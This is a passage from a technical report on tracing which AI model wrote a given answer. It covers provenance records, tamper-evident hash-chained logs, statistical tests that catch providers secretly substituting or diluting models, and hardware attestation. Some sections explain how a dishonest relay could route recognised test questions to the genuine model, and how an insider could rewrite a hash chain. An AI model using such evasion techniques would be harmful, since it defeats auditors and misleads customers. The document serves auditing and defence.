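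OpenRouter can also include a fuller account in the response, listing the providers it considered and any step that altered the request. In its sample, a compression step cut a conversation from 42 messages to 30. If a customer's first message said she was pregnant and a later answer ignored it, an investigator would want to know whether a step like this had removed the message. But OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes the feature as experimental and off by default, and warns that any field may change without notice.

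According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a response after a fallback names the model that answered, lists every attempt, and marks the point where one model took over from another. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model in its model directory, so a developer who wants to know where a blocked request went has to save that response. The fallback, still in beta, covers only safety refusals. If the requested model is overloaded, the API returns an error, and the customer's or the gateway's software handles any rerouting.

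How a customer reaches a model also affects what the response contains. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, explains that Inspect records which model served each answer. Inspect can use the fallback feature only through Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, it ignores the setting and gives a warning.

Zairi (2026), in *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, reported that an older interface on Microsoft's Azure returned "gpt-5-2025-08-07", while a newer one returned "gpt-5-01", a label the customer had chosen. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was intentional, since a customer can move a deployment to a new model without changing any code, and advised recording the model and version at deployment. Because the newer interface returns only the customer's label, someone has to update that record every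 time the model behind the label changes.

### Requested model and response model

In February 2026, a subscriber to OpenAI's coding tool Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" had answered, according to a post in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread about GPT-5.3-Codex users being rerouted to the older model. The response had contained the right model name, but the subscriber could see it only with the extra logging. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes a plan to notify people rerouted by cybersecurity checks.

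OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for the two names. It logs each operation, such as a call to a model, as a timed record called a span. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name of the model that generated the response, such as "gpt-4-0613". If the pharmacy kept only the first field, all its model B records would contain the alias.

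OpenTelemetry's standard requires software to record the requested model when it is available, but only recommends recording the response model. It also requires a provider name, though this can be wrong. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program that recognises the format may record "openai" when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry suggests that the model names and the server's address may help identify the real system. These fields were still at the development stage in April 2026.

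When a record has only an alias, an investigator can sometimes work out the version from the date. For example, OpenAI's changelog lists a move of the alias `chat-latest` to a new version under 7 October 2026. That would probably be enough to identify the version behind an answer from 5 October, but for an answer from the morning of the 7th, the investigator would also need the hour of the change.

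A trace identifier links records held by different companies. The pharmacy's application generates a long random number and sends it with the request. The gateway saves the number and passes it to the provider, which also saves it. An investigator can then ask all three companies for everything filed under that number.

This fails if any company along the way drops the number. As a backup, each company can record the identifier the next company assigns, as OpenRouter does with the provider's. The investigator can then still reach the provider's record, but has to follow the links one company at a time, as under the EU's one-step rule for food.

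### The record for one answer

In this example, the assistant told the customer on 2 December that ibuprofen was safe with her lisinopril, eight days after a new version of model B went live. The record below combines Schmalbach's fields with a trace identifier, a serving code, parent identifiers (which point to the materials used in the answer) and a hash. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one.

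| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | t-58c20e | Application, then copied by everyone |
| Answer identifier | ans-04417 | Application |
| Customer account | Held separately, under restricted access | Application |
| Parent identifiers | prompt-v31, leaflet-lisinopril-v12, call-90317 | Application |
| Time served | 2 December 2026, 09:14:03 UTC | Gateway |
| Router version and reason | r-17, "general question" | Gateway |
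| Requested model | model-b-latest (moving alias) | Gateway |
| Resolved model | model-b-2026-11-24 | Provider |
| Provider | Model B's provider | Gateway |
| Provider's own identifier | call-90317 | Provider |
| Serving code | k-8841 | Provider |
| Region class | Data zone | Provider |
| Service tier and effort | Standard, medium | Provider |
| Attempts and fallback | One attempt, no fallback | Gateway |
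| Safety intervention | None | Provider |
| Tools | Leaflet search, one call | Application |
| Input shortened | No | Gateway |
| Completion status | Complete | Provider |
| Hash of question and answer | 3fa9… | Application |
| Redactions | Meaning of k-8841 (trade secret, visible to auditors) | Provider |

Most of these fields have a counterpart in food or drug law.

| Food or drug tracing | AI answer |
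|---|---|
| Serial number on one box | Answer identifier |
| Lot code | Resolved model, provider and serving code together |
| Lot code source | The provider that ran the model |
| Critical tracking events | Application sends the request, gateway routes it, provider answers, application delivers the answer |
| Key data elements | Time, requested model, attempts, region and the other facts recorded at each event |
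| Record of a transformation | Parent identifiers |

Food law doesn't require a record of the final sale, but the pharmacy needs to record each delivery and link it to the customer's account so that it can warn people if model-b-2026-11-24 proves faulty.

Storage is cheap at this scale. If a record takes up 2 kilobytes, 10,000 answers a day produce 20 megabytes, or 7.3 gigabytes a year. Also saving the full text, including the instructions, chat history and leaflet passages, might add 20 kilobytes an answer, or 73 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing both would cost about $2.40 a month at the end of the first year and about $14 a month after six years, the retention period in US drug law. Even for a provider with a billion answers a day, a year of 2-kilobyte records would take up 730 terabytes and cost about $22,000 a month to store.

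The larger costs are building the system and controlling who can use it. With four tracking events per answer, the pharmacy would accumulate 14.6 million records a year, and staff would need software to search them by version, host and customer.

### When two models write one answer

An AI product can treat a combined answer the way the salad factory treats a mixed lot, by giving it a new identifier and recording what went into it. Suppose model C drafts an answer, the draft fails a quality check, and model A rewrites it. The record for the finished answer lists its parents, which are the draft from model C, the call to model A, the system prompt and any leaflet passage.

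Suppose 400 of model A's 6,000 daily answers begin as drafts from model C. If the log recorded only the last model to work on each answer, and model C turned out to be faulty, a search for model C's output would miss all 400.

A model that took part in a request isn't always a parent of the answer. With Anthropic's fallback, this depends on how the customer's software receives the text. If a streamed answer changes models midway, both models are parents. If the software asked for the whole answer at once, the API drops the first model's unfinished text and the fallback model starts over. Only the fallback model is then a parent, although the response still lists the abandoned attempt. A salad factory would likewise record a delivered lot it never used, but would not list it as an ingredient.

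The record of a replayed answer should also include the identifier of its parent, the original answer. OpenRouter includes this identifier in its record when it serves a stored answer again. If the original was wrong, the pharmacy can search its saved records for that identifier and find every customer who received a copy. The experimental metadata can't be used for this because OpenRouter removes it from replayed answers.

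Earlier messages in a chat are also ingredients. If model B wrongly says that two drugs are safe together and the customer then asks model A how many tablets to take, model A's input includes model B's mistake. The record for each answer can list the previous answer as its parent, so an investigator can work back through a long chat one answer at a time without every record having to list all the earlier ones.

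### Privacy and deleted logs

Questions to a pharmacy can reveal a pregnancy, a psychiatric condition or an overdose. OpenTelemetry's current fields leave out message text unless a developer chooses to include it. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captured prompts to let developers turn the capture off, and gave privacy and data size among its reasons.

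The pharmacy could store a hash in place of the text. If the customer later produced a screenshot, staff could type out the words, hash them and check for a match. But questions about medicines are short and predictable, so somebody who stole the log could hash a million likely questions and look for matches. Mixing a random value into each text before hashing it prevents this, provided the value stays secret.

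A hash also can't show which of 24,000 customers received dangerous advice, because nobody can read the advice from it, so the pharmacy needs to keep the text for some time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access, and logging each time somebody looks at the evidence. The pharmacy can then delete a customer's text without altering the main log. After that it can no longer check what the answer contained, but it still has the record of which model produced it.

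Providers may delete their logs before anyone notices a harm. According to longform.social, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and offers no zero-retention agreements for them. If another provider deleted its logs after 30 days, a complaint made in February about an answer from 2 December would arrive after the logs were gone. Schmalbach notes that OpenRouter customers can restrict their requests to providers with a zero-retention policy. A pharmacy that did this to protect its customers might be the only company with a record of the conversation.

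Some laws set minimum retention periods, but the pharmacy's best protection is to save the provider's part of the record when the answer arrives. The provider would then need to keep only a list explaining its serving codes. That list would contain no customer information, and its growth wouldn't depend on how many questions the provider answered. If the provider changed its software three times a day, the list would grow by about 1,100 lines a year.

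### A log that reveals later changes

After a serious complaint, somebody at the pharmacy might be tempted to edit the log. Ojewale and colleagues make such edits detectable with a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before. Their open-source software uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and calculates

hash of record *n* = SHA-256(contents of record *n* + hash of record *n* − 1)

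with the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash for the first record. The log also covers human decisions, such as who approved a model and on what conditions. Suppose the pharmacy's log has three records. (The hashes below are invented and shortened, as real ones run to 64 characters.)

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 September: chief pharmacist approves model B after tests on model-b-2026-08-20 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
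| 2 | 24 November: alias now points to model-b-2026-11-24 | 7c1e | 42d9 |
| 3 | 2 December: model-b-2026-11-24 produces ans-04417 | 42d9 | b05f |

The three records show that the version behind the harmful answer was not the one the pharmacist had approved. An employee who wanted to hide this might edit record 1 so that the approval appeared to cover all later versions. The edited record would have a new hash, say 93aa, while record 2 would still contain the original, 7c1e. Checking software recalculates each hash in order and reports the first mismatch.

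The employee could get round this by recalculating the hashes of records 1, 2 and 3, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Deleting record 3 would be even easier, since records 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. With hashes alone, this holds only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the latest hash from somewhere else. The researchers suggest, among other things, lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service and having each company sign its records cryptographically. If the pharmacy lodged its latest hash once a day, an employee could still rewrite up to a day's records, covering about 10,000 answers. Lodging it hourly would reduce that to about 417.

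Sharing logs between companies again risks exposing trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a company publish a signed pointer to a record, with a few non-sensitive fields such as the model version and a hash. The pharmacy's auditor could then confirm that the provider's record existed and matched the pharmacy's, without reading its contents. A draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes signed receipts for AI agents, which an auditor could check without contacting the issuing company. The receipts would remain useful even if the provider deleted its logs or went out of business. The draft is one contributor's proposal and has no official standing.

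A chain also can't reveal a record that nobody wrote. Comparing logs can help. If the gateway recorded 3,000 requests to model B in a day and the provider recorded 2,990, ten are missing from the provider's log. But if the provider ran a cheaper model on 2 December and logged it as "model-b-2026-11-24", the counts and hashes would still match, and the signature would prove only that the provider made the entry.

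## Testing whether a provider serves the model it names

The pharmacy can check the model name in a log by sending the provider questions and comparing the replies with the named model's, since it can't inspect the provider's servers.

These tests look for substitution, where a provider serves a different model than the one it names on every request, and dilution, where it does so on only a fraction of requests. If one of model C's two hosts substituted a cheaper model, all 500 of that host's daily answers would come from the wrong model. If the host swapped the model on only 10% of requests, 50 answers would, and an employee who tried a few questions would probably notice nothing odd.

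### What auditors have found

Much of the evidence for false names comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts, without documenting where they send the requests. It excludes gateways that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter. Many of the resellers' users are in countries where the official services are unavailable. The researchers found 17 resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time of writing.

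Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models from each of three popular resellers, labelled A, E and H. This gave 24 endpoints, each an address where a reseller answers requests for one model. The team used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that finds the known model whose replies are closest to those received. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model the reseller named.

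| Model named | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same | Same | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same | Gemma-2-9B |
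| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these substitutions look like cost-cutting. Reseller H charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, and its replies matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. But the replies H sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, which is larger and more expensive, so that swap would have lost money.

The tool may also have named the wrong substitute for some resellers, because it picks the nearest model in its collection even when none is close. Official GPT-5 replies were at a distance of 13 from the stored GPT-5 fingerprint. The "GPT-5" replies from A and E were at distances of 21 and 24 from the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, their closest match. Both resellers also scored within eight percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. The CISPA team acknowledges that this gap is much smaller than one would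 expect from a model with nine billion weights. The results give good reason to doubt that A and E served an unaltered GPT-5, but weaker reason to believe that they served GLM-4-9B.

On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a question about a woman in labour with major bleeding who asked to move to another hospital, the official service chose the right answer in all three runs, while all three resellers chose the same wrong one every time. This is the most worrying result for a pharmacy because LLMmap still identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers. The researchers conjecture that the resellers served the real model but cut the amount of reasoning it could do before answering. If a pharmacy's provider did this, the log would show the correct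 model name even though many of the answers were wrong.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Their system, GateScope, asks 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and requires the model to show its steps. For each model, a classifier learns from official replies what to expect, including the number and length of the model's steps and how often its answer is right.

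The classifier recognised 97% of official GPT-5 replies as GPT-5. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The classifier recognised at least 89% of the replies from five of them, and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% from the other four. A gateway could get a result of 48% by sending half its GPT-5 requests to another model, or by adding its own instructions and changing the style of every reply.

GateScope also held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference, changed it midway and asked about it near the end. Official GPT-4o passed every memory check in all five runs. One gateway's version passed the check at turn 24 in only one of five runs. That gateway may have switched to a weaker model or silently dropped the earlier messages, and the replies alone don't show which.

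### Fraud, error and legitimate variation

A failed test has several possible explanations. A reseller that sells GPT-5 but knowingly serves something cheaper commits fraud. The provider may also have made an error, as Anthropic did in its 2025 misrouting, or a host may run the right weights with its own settings, which can be legitimate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold under one name matches another model, but add that this does not establish what the operator intended. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence such as the reseller's invoices from its suppliers.

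Hosts of the same open-weight model can differ a great deal without any of them lying. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied such hosts in the last quarter of 2025. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own, but speed and context length (how much text the model can take in at once) varied much more. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%. Some reported success but returned an empty reply. The researchers work for AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts and so benefits if customers believe hosts differ. They did not test whether the hosts ran identical weights.

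The difference in context length could matter most for the pharmacy, because a long chat with a leaflet passage attached might fit on one of model C's hosts but exceed the limit on the other.

Differences in settings are harder for an auditor to handle because hosts rarely document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several, including the default system prompt, repetition penalties, and the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. An auditor who compares every host with a single reference setup will mistake some of these choices for substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) found that providers' system prompts caused text-based tests to flag honest providers. Its own test is based on which tool a model chooses in a given situation, not on the wording of its replies. In the paper's experiments, this test distinguished all 630 pairs of model checkpoints. A similar test might suit the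 medicines assistant, which has to decide when to search the leaflets.

### Questions chosen to tell models apart

LLMmap needs the least from the provider, only its replies to a short list of questions chosen because different models answer them in characteristic ways. The software converts the replies into the coordinates of a point, measures the straight-line distance to a stored point for each known model, and picks the closest. With only two coordinates, replies at (3, 4) would be 5 units from a model at (0, 0) and 2 units from a model at (3, 6), so the second model would be the match.

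The tester first has to collect replies from a genuine copy of every model the endpoint might be serving. The CISPA team recommends sending at least 24 questions and flagging the endpoint if the nearest model isn't the one the provider names, or if its distance is more than 1.25 times what the official service gives. The second rule caught three endpoints in the audit that the first had passed.

### Comparing two samples of text

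*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't need a library of candidate models. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider, collects about ten replies per prompt from each, and tests whether the two samples could have come from the same source.

To compare two replies to the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then calculates

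gap = (average match within the trusted sample) + (average match within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

Suppose two trusted replies match at 30 positions on average, two of the provider's replies match at 34, and a trusted reply and a provider's reply match at 26. The gap is 30 + 34 − (2 × 26) = 12. If the same model produced both samples, the three averages would be about equal and the gap would be close to zero. To test whether 12 is large, the software pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new samples and recalculates the gap, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these splits produce a gap of 12 or more, it reports a difference.

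In simulations with 25 prompts, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The simulated changes included rounding the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. Complete swaps to a different model were easier to detect, except between Llama models, where the test missed about one in four swaps.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine providers in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They counted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 did. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. These results are more than two years old and are a poor guide to what any of the providers does today.

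The trusted sample can also be the provider's own earlier replies, which would be useful for model B if the pharmacy has no independent copy to compare it with. If the pharmacy saved a few hundred replies when its pharmacist approved the August version and repeated the prompts each week, it would have a good chance of noticing the change of 24 November even without an announcement.

### How often the tests are wrong

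Auditors don't know which model an endpoint on the open market actually serves, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also built six endpoints of their own. Three served the model they named, while the others served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Test | Honest endpoint flagged (false alarm) | Substitution missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
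| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 resale endpoints would fail by chance on average, so false alarms of this kind can't explain 11 failures. But the trial was easier than real life because LLMmap's collection included all the substitutes and none of the endpoints diluted or rounded.

The same error rates make a larger share of alarms false when most providers are honest. Suppose one endpoint in 20 serves a different model from the one it names, and auditors run 1,000 tests with LLMmap. About 50 tests would be on those endpoints, and LLMmap would flag 47 or 48 of them. It would also flag 28 or 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Model Equality Testing would produce about 41 correct alarms and 44 false ones.

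Repeating a test filters out false alarms that arise by chance. If two tests are independent, an honest endpoint fails both only 0.09% of the time at LLMmap's false-alarm rate. Repetition doesn't help when a system prompt or an unusual temperature caused the failure, because the second test will fail for the same reason.

### Ranking one reply against a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires the auditor to run a genuine copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models such as model C. But the auditor sends the provider each prompt only once, and can use ordinary questions that a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise as a test.

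For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 replies on the genuine copy and scores each one. The score is based on how high each token in the reply stood on the genuine model's list of likely next tokens. A reply made up of the most likely tokens gets a low score, and one full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. The auditor then ranks the provider's single reply against the 100. If it scores higher than 97 of them, its rank is 0.97.

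A single rank of 0.97 doesn't show that the provider swapped the model, since genuine replies sometimes rank that high too. Over 100 prompts, an honest provider's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten above 0.9. If 30 were above 0.9, the replies would be too surprising to have come from the genuine model. A standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

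Zhu and colleagues tried the test on three small models with different amounts of rounding, and averaged its detection rate over dilution levels from 0 to 100%. It detected 4-bit copies between 39% and 64% of the time. For two of the models, it detected 8-bit copies only 5% of the time, which is what false alarms alone would produce. If one of model C's hosts rounded its copy to 8 bits, the pharmacy would probably not detect it with this test.

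In their comparison, one host serving a Mistral model failed Model Equality Testing every time but usually passed the new test. The researchers traced this to a missing space at the start of each reply. Model Equality Testing compares characters position by position, so the missing space shifted everything after it. When they put the space back, the failure rate dropped from 100% to 21%. An auditor who published the first result would have accused the host of swapping models because of a missing space.

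### Five multiple-choice questions

By October 2026, a test could cost less than five cents. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for relays, the paper's term for services that pass a customer's requests on to models run by others. The test needs replies from the relay and from an official source, but not the model's weights.

The auditor asks five questions, 50 times each. Each question tells the model to choose from a fixed set of letters, numbers or colours, and models pick some answers more often than others. Suppose the genuine model picked "seven" in 700 of 1,000 stored replies, and the relay picks it in 20 of 50. If both were the same model, the best estimate of its rate would be 720 in 1,050, so the relay would be expected to pick "seven" about 34 times. A chi-squared test, which compares the actual and expected counts, gives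 a probability of less than one in 100,000 that a gap this large would arise by chance. The method then combines the five results so that strong evidence from one question can outweigh weak evidence from the other four. This helps when a relay recognises some of the questions and sends those to the genuine model.

The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and tried each one as a substitute for each of the others. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. For those four, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The relay served the model it named in only one in 16 of those cases, so this figure mostly measures how well the test detects swaps.

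The test is also sensitive to changes in settings. When the researchers served the right model but told it to write in lower case, or made a change of similar size, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected, passing at least 69% of the time under minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. A gateway that adds even a harmless instruction to every request could therefore fail the test while serving the correct model.

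The same counts also give an estimate of the share of requests that went to a substitute. In simulations where half the requests did, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 replies to each question and less than two with 500.

### Measuring dilution with random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) covers dilution in more detail. Its method, IRIS, relies on language models being bad at producing random output. When asked for a string of coin tosses, one model may alternate between heads and tails too often, while another repeats itself. IRIS asks for a coin toss, a digit, a number within a range, or a short string of digits, none of which has a correct answer that a model could have memorised.

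The preparation happens before the auditor contacts the suspect provider. The auditor collects replies from a trusted copy of the named model and from a library of likely substitutes. Software describes each reply with 179 numbers, such as how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow which, and how long the runs are. A classifier learns from these to estimate the probability that a reply came from the named model. The less probable that is, the higher the reply's score:

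score = −log(probability that the named model wrote it)

A reply that the classifier gives a 90% chance of being genuine scores 0.1, and one it gives a 1% chance scores 4.6. To look for substitution, IRIS averages all the scores. Under dilution, most replies are genuine and would pull the average back towards normal, so IRIS counts the atypical replies, which are those that score above a threshold.

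The method treats the provider's output as a mixture:

Q = (1 − e)P + eR

Here P is the pattern of replies from the named model, R is the pattern from the substitute, and e is the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. The value of e is 0 for an honest provider and 1 for a provider that always substitutes.

The genuine model produces atypical replies at a known rate, a, and the substitute produces them at a higher rate, q. The auditor measures both during the preparation. In a mixture, the expected rate of atypical replies is

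f = (1 − e)a + eq

which rearranges to

e = (f − a)/(q − a)

Suppose the pharmacy tests one of model C's hosts. Genuine replies are atypical 2% of the time (a = 0.02), and the suspected substitute's replies are atypical 50% of the time (q = 0.50). The pharmacy sends 500 requests and counts 34 atypical replies, so f = 34/500 = 0.068.

e = (0.068 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02) = 0.048/0.48 = 0.10

The host seems to be sending about one request in ten to the substitute, or 50 of its 500 daily answers. The sampling error on 34 replies is fairly large, with a 95% range for e of about 5% to 15%. If the substitute were not in the library, the pharmacy wouldn't know q. But q cannot be more than 1, so e would be at least 0.048/0.98, or about 5%.

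The result is much less certain with fewer requests. In a test of 80, an honest host would give five or more atypical replies about 2% of the time, so five is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. A host diluting at 10% would reach that threshold only 64% of the time. Smaller fractions are even harder to detect. To catch 1% dilution 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the pharmacy would need nearly 6,000 requests, about as many as the host answers for it in 12 days.

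When a provider uses a substitute model for only a fraction of requests, detecting the substitution takes more requests as that fraction shrinks. Halving the fraction roughly doubles the number needed if the substitute often gives replies that the genuine model almost never would, but quadruples it if the two models behave alike.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on replies from 17 models available through OpenRouter, which make 272 pairs of a named model and a substitute. At 30% dilution and with 80 requests, its average power was 0.85 across the 218 pairs that were different enough to test, and its false-alarm rate was 0.017. The other 54 pairs included close relatives, which is a limitation because a provider's most tempting substitute may be a smaller model from the same family. The estimate of e was typically within 0.04 of the true value. When the researchers removed the true substitute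 from the library, average power fell only to 0.78.

They also used IRIS to compare pairs of real hosts serving the same open-weight model, and it could tell the two hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute this to rounding and to differences in kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. So IRIS would probably find a difference between model C's two hosts even if both are honest. To learn which host is closer to the original, the pharmacy would have to compare each one with a trusted copy.

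### What a result applies to

All these tests describe an endpoint during the test. If the pharmacy tests model B's provider on 5 December, the result doesn't show which model answered the customer on 2 December. Even if the provider had diluted at a steady 10% all week, the pharmacy would know only that her answer had about a one-in-ten chance of coming from the substitute. (The wording of her answer may offer a clue, but a single text contains far less evidence than hundreds of replies.)

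If the pharmacy sends its test through a gateway with fallbacks switched on, some replies may come from another provider, and the result will look like dilution. The pharmacy should therefore restrict the test to one provider. It should also send the test from its usual account, since a dishonest provider could treat a known auditor differently.

A provider may also recognise the test questions. Few pharmacy customers ask for a random letter 50 times, so a relay that detected these requests could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The rank-based test is less vulnerable because the pharmacy could use real customers' questions with the personal details removed. However, Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows exactly how the test works.

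Passing these tests doesn't prove that a provider serves the model it names. The tests miss some substitutions and most light rounding, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin point out that a weaker model can be trained to pass as another. According to the CISPA team, several resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but the team regards a pass only as an absence of evidence of substitution. Stronger assurance has to come from the machine that runs the model, for example through attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software and weights the machine is running.

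Regular testing at least helps to date a change. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating a few questions every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw replies. Suppose one of model C's hosts passes every morning through 1 December, then fails on the 2nd, 3rd and 4th. The change probably happened between the mornings of the 1st and 2nd, so the pharmacy could start with the 1,500 or so answers the host gave between the last pass and the third failure.

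## Hardware and cryptographic proof of which model ran

Statistical tests need dozens or hundreds of replies, but the customer who asked about ibuprofen and lisinopril on 2 December received only one. To establish which model wrote it, the pharmacy needs the provider's machine to create evidence along with the answer, in a form the provider couldn't easily forge. The chip that ran the model can sign such evidence with little extra computation. Proving mathematically that the model's weights lead to that answer takes far more. Other methods, which fall between these two in the computation they need, save a small sample of the model's internal values for an auditor to recheck.

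### Attestation step by step

Some processors can run software in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that not even the machine's operating system can read or change what is inside. The processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. This signed statement is called an attestation, and anyone who receives it can compare the hash with the one they expect.

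For a language model, the sealed area has to cover both the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the arithmetic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine a recent Intel or AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU for this purpose. According to Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in sealed areas, attestation records a machine's state at launch, so it can miss weights that the server loads later. The server's software therefore hashes the weights itself and adds the result to the attestation.

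If one of model C's hosts worked this way, the pharmacy would rely on different parties at each step.

| Step | Whom the pharmacy has to trust |
|---|---|
| The processor hashes the server software as it starts | The chip maker, to have built the measuring hardware correctly |
| The server software hashes model C's weights | Whoever reviewed the software's source code, which has to be public |
| The server creates a signing key inside the sealed area | The same reviewers, and the chip maker to keep the area sealed |
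| The chip signs both hashes, the server's public key and a random number from the pharmacy | The chip maker, to guard its own keys |
| The server signs each answer together with the request and the weights hash | Nobody new |
| The pharmacy checks the signatures and compares the hashes | Its own checking software, and model C's developer for the genuine weights |

The random number prevents the host from presenting an old attestation. The public key lets the pharmacy recognise later signatures from the same server. For each answer, the server produces

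signature = Sign(hash of weights, hash of request, hash of answer)

If the host passed the request to a smaller model on an ordinary machine, that machine couldn't produce a valid signature. If somebody changed one word of the answer afterwards, its hash would no longer match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a signed commitment to the input before the model runs, so nobody can swap the input later. Its system hashes the weights only once, at startup, and reuses that hash.

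The pharmacy now has to trust the chip maker instead of the host's word. That means trusting the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee. The host owns the machine, so it is well placed to attempt such an attack.

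### What secure hardware costs

Cai and colleagues turned to hardware after finding software tests unreliable. They trained classifiers to tell the original model's replies from those of a copy with rounded weights, and the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. They also sent 100 questions to commercial hosts with randomness turned off and compared the replies with those of a local copy. The replies never matched exactly, so an auditor couldn't use exact matching either.

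The team then ran Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on one H100 with the sealed area on and off.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Sealed area on | Sealed area off | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 2.9% |

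A customer wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds. The last row matters most to a busy host, which would need about three more GPUs for every hundred it already runs. But the test used an eight-billion-weight model on a single GPU. Larger models spread their work over several GPUs, and protecting the traffic between them may add more overhead. The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and *Attestable Audit* (2026) names the later Blackwell and Rubin generations as suitable too.

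### Which providers the pharmacy could require to attest

The pharmacy can make attestation a condition of its contracts with model C's hosts, because it can get its 1,000 daily answers elsewhere if they refuse. It can also download the weights and calculate the expected hash itself. A stored copy with rounded weights would have a different hash. A host that rounded the weights after loading them would need different software or settings, which the attestation should also cover.

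At least one host, Tinfoil, already offers something similar. It publishes a commitment to the weights it serves, ties that commitment to its servers, and lets the customer's software check it on every request. Elsewhere, according to noze, the evidence available in production is an ordinary log, and Amazon's Bedrock leaves its log of model calls off by default.

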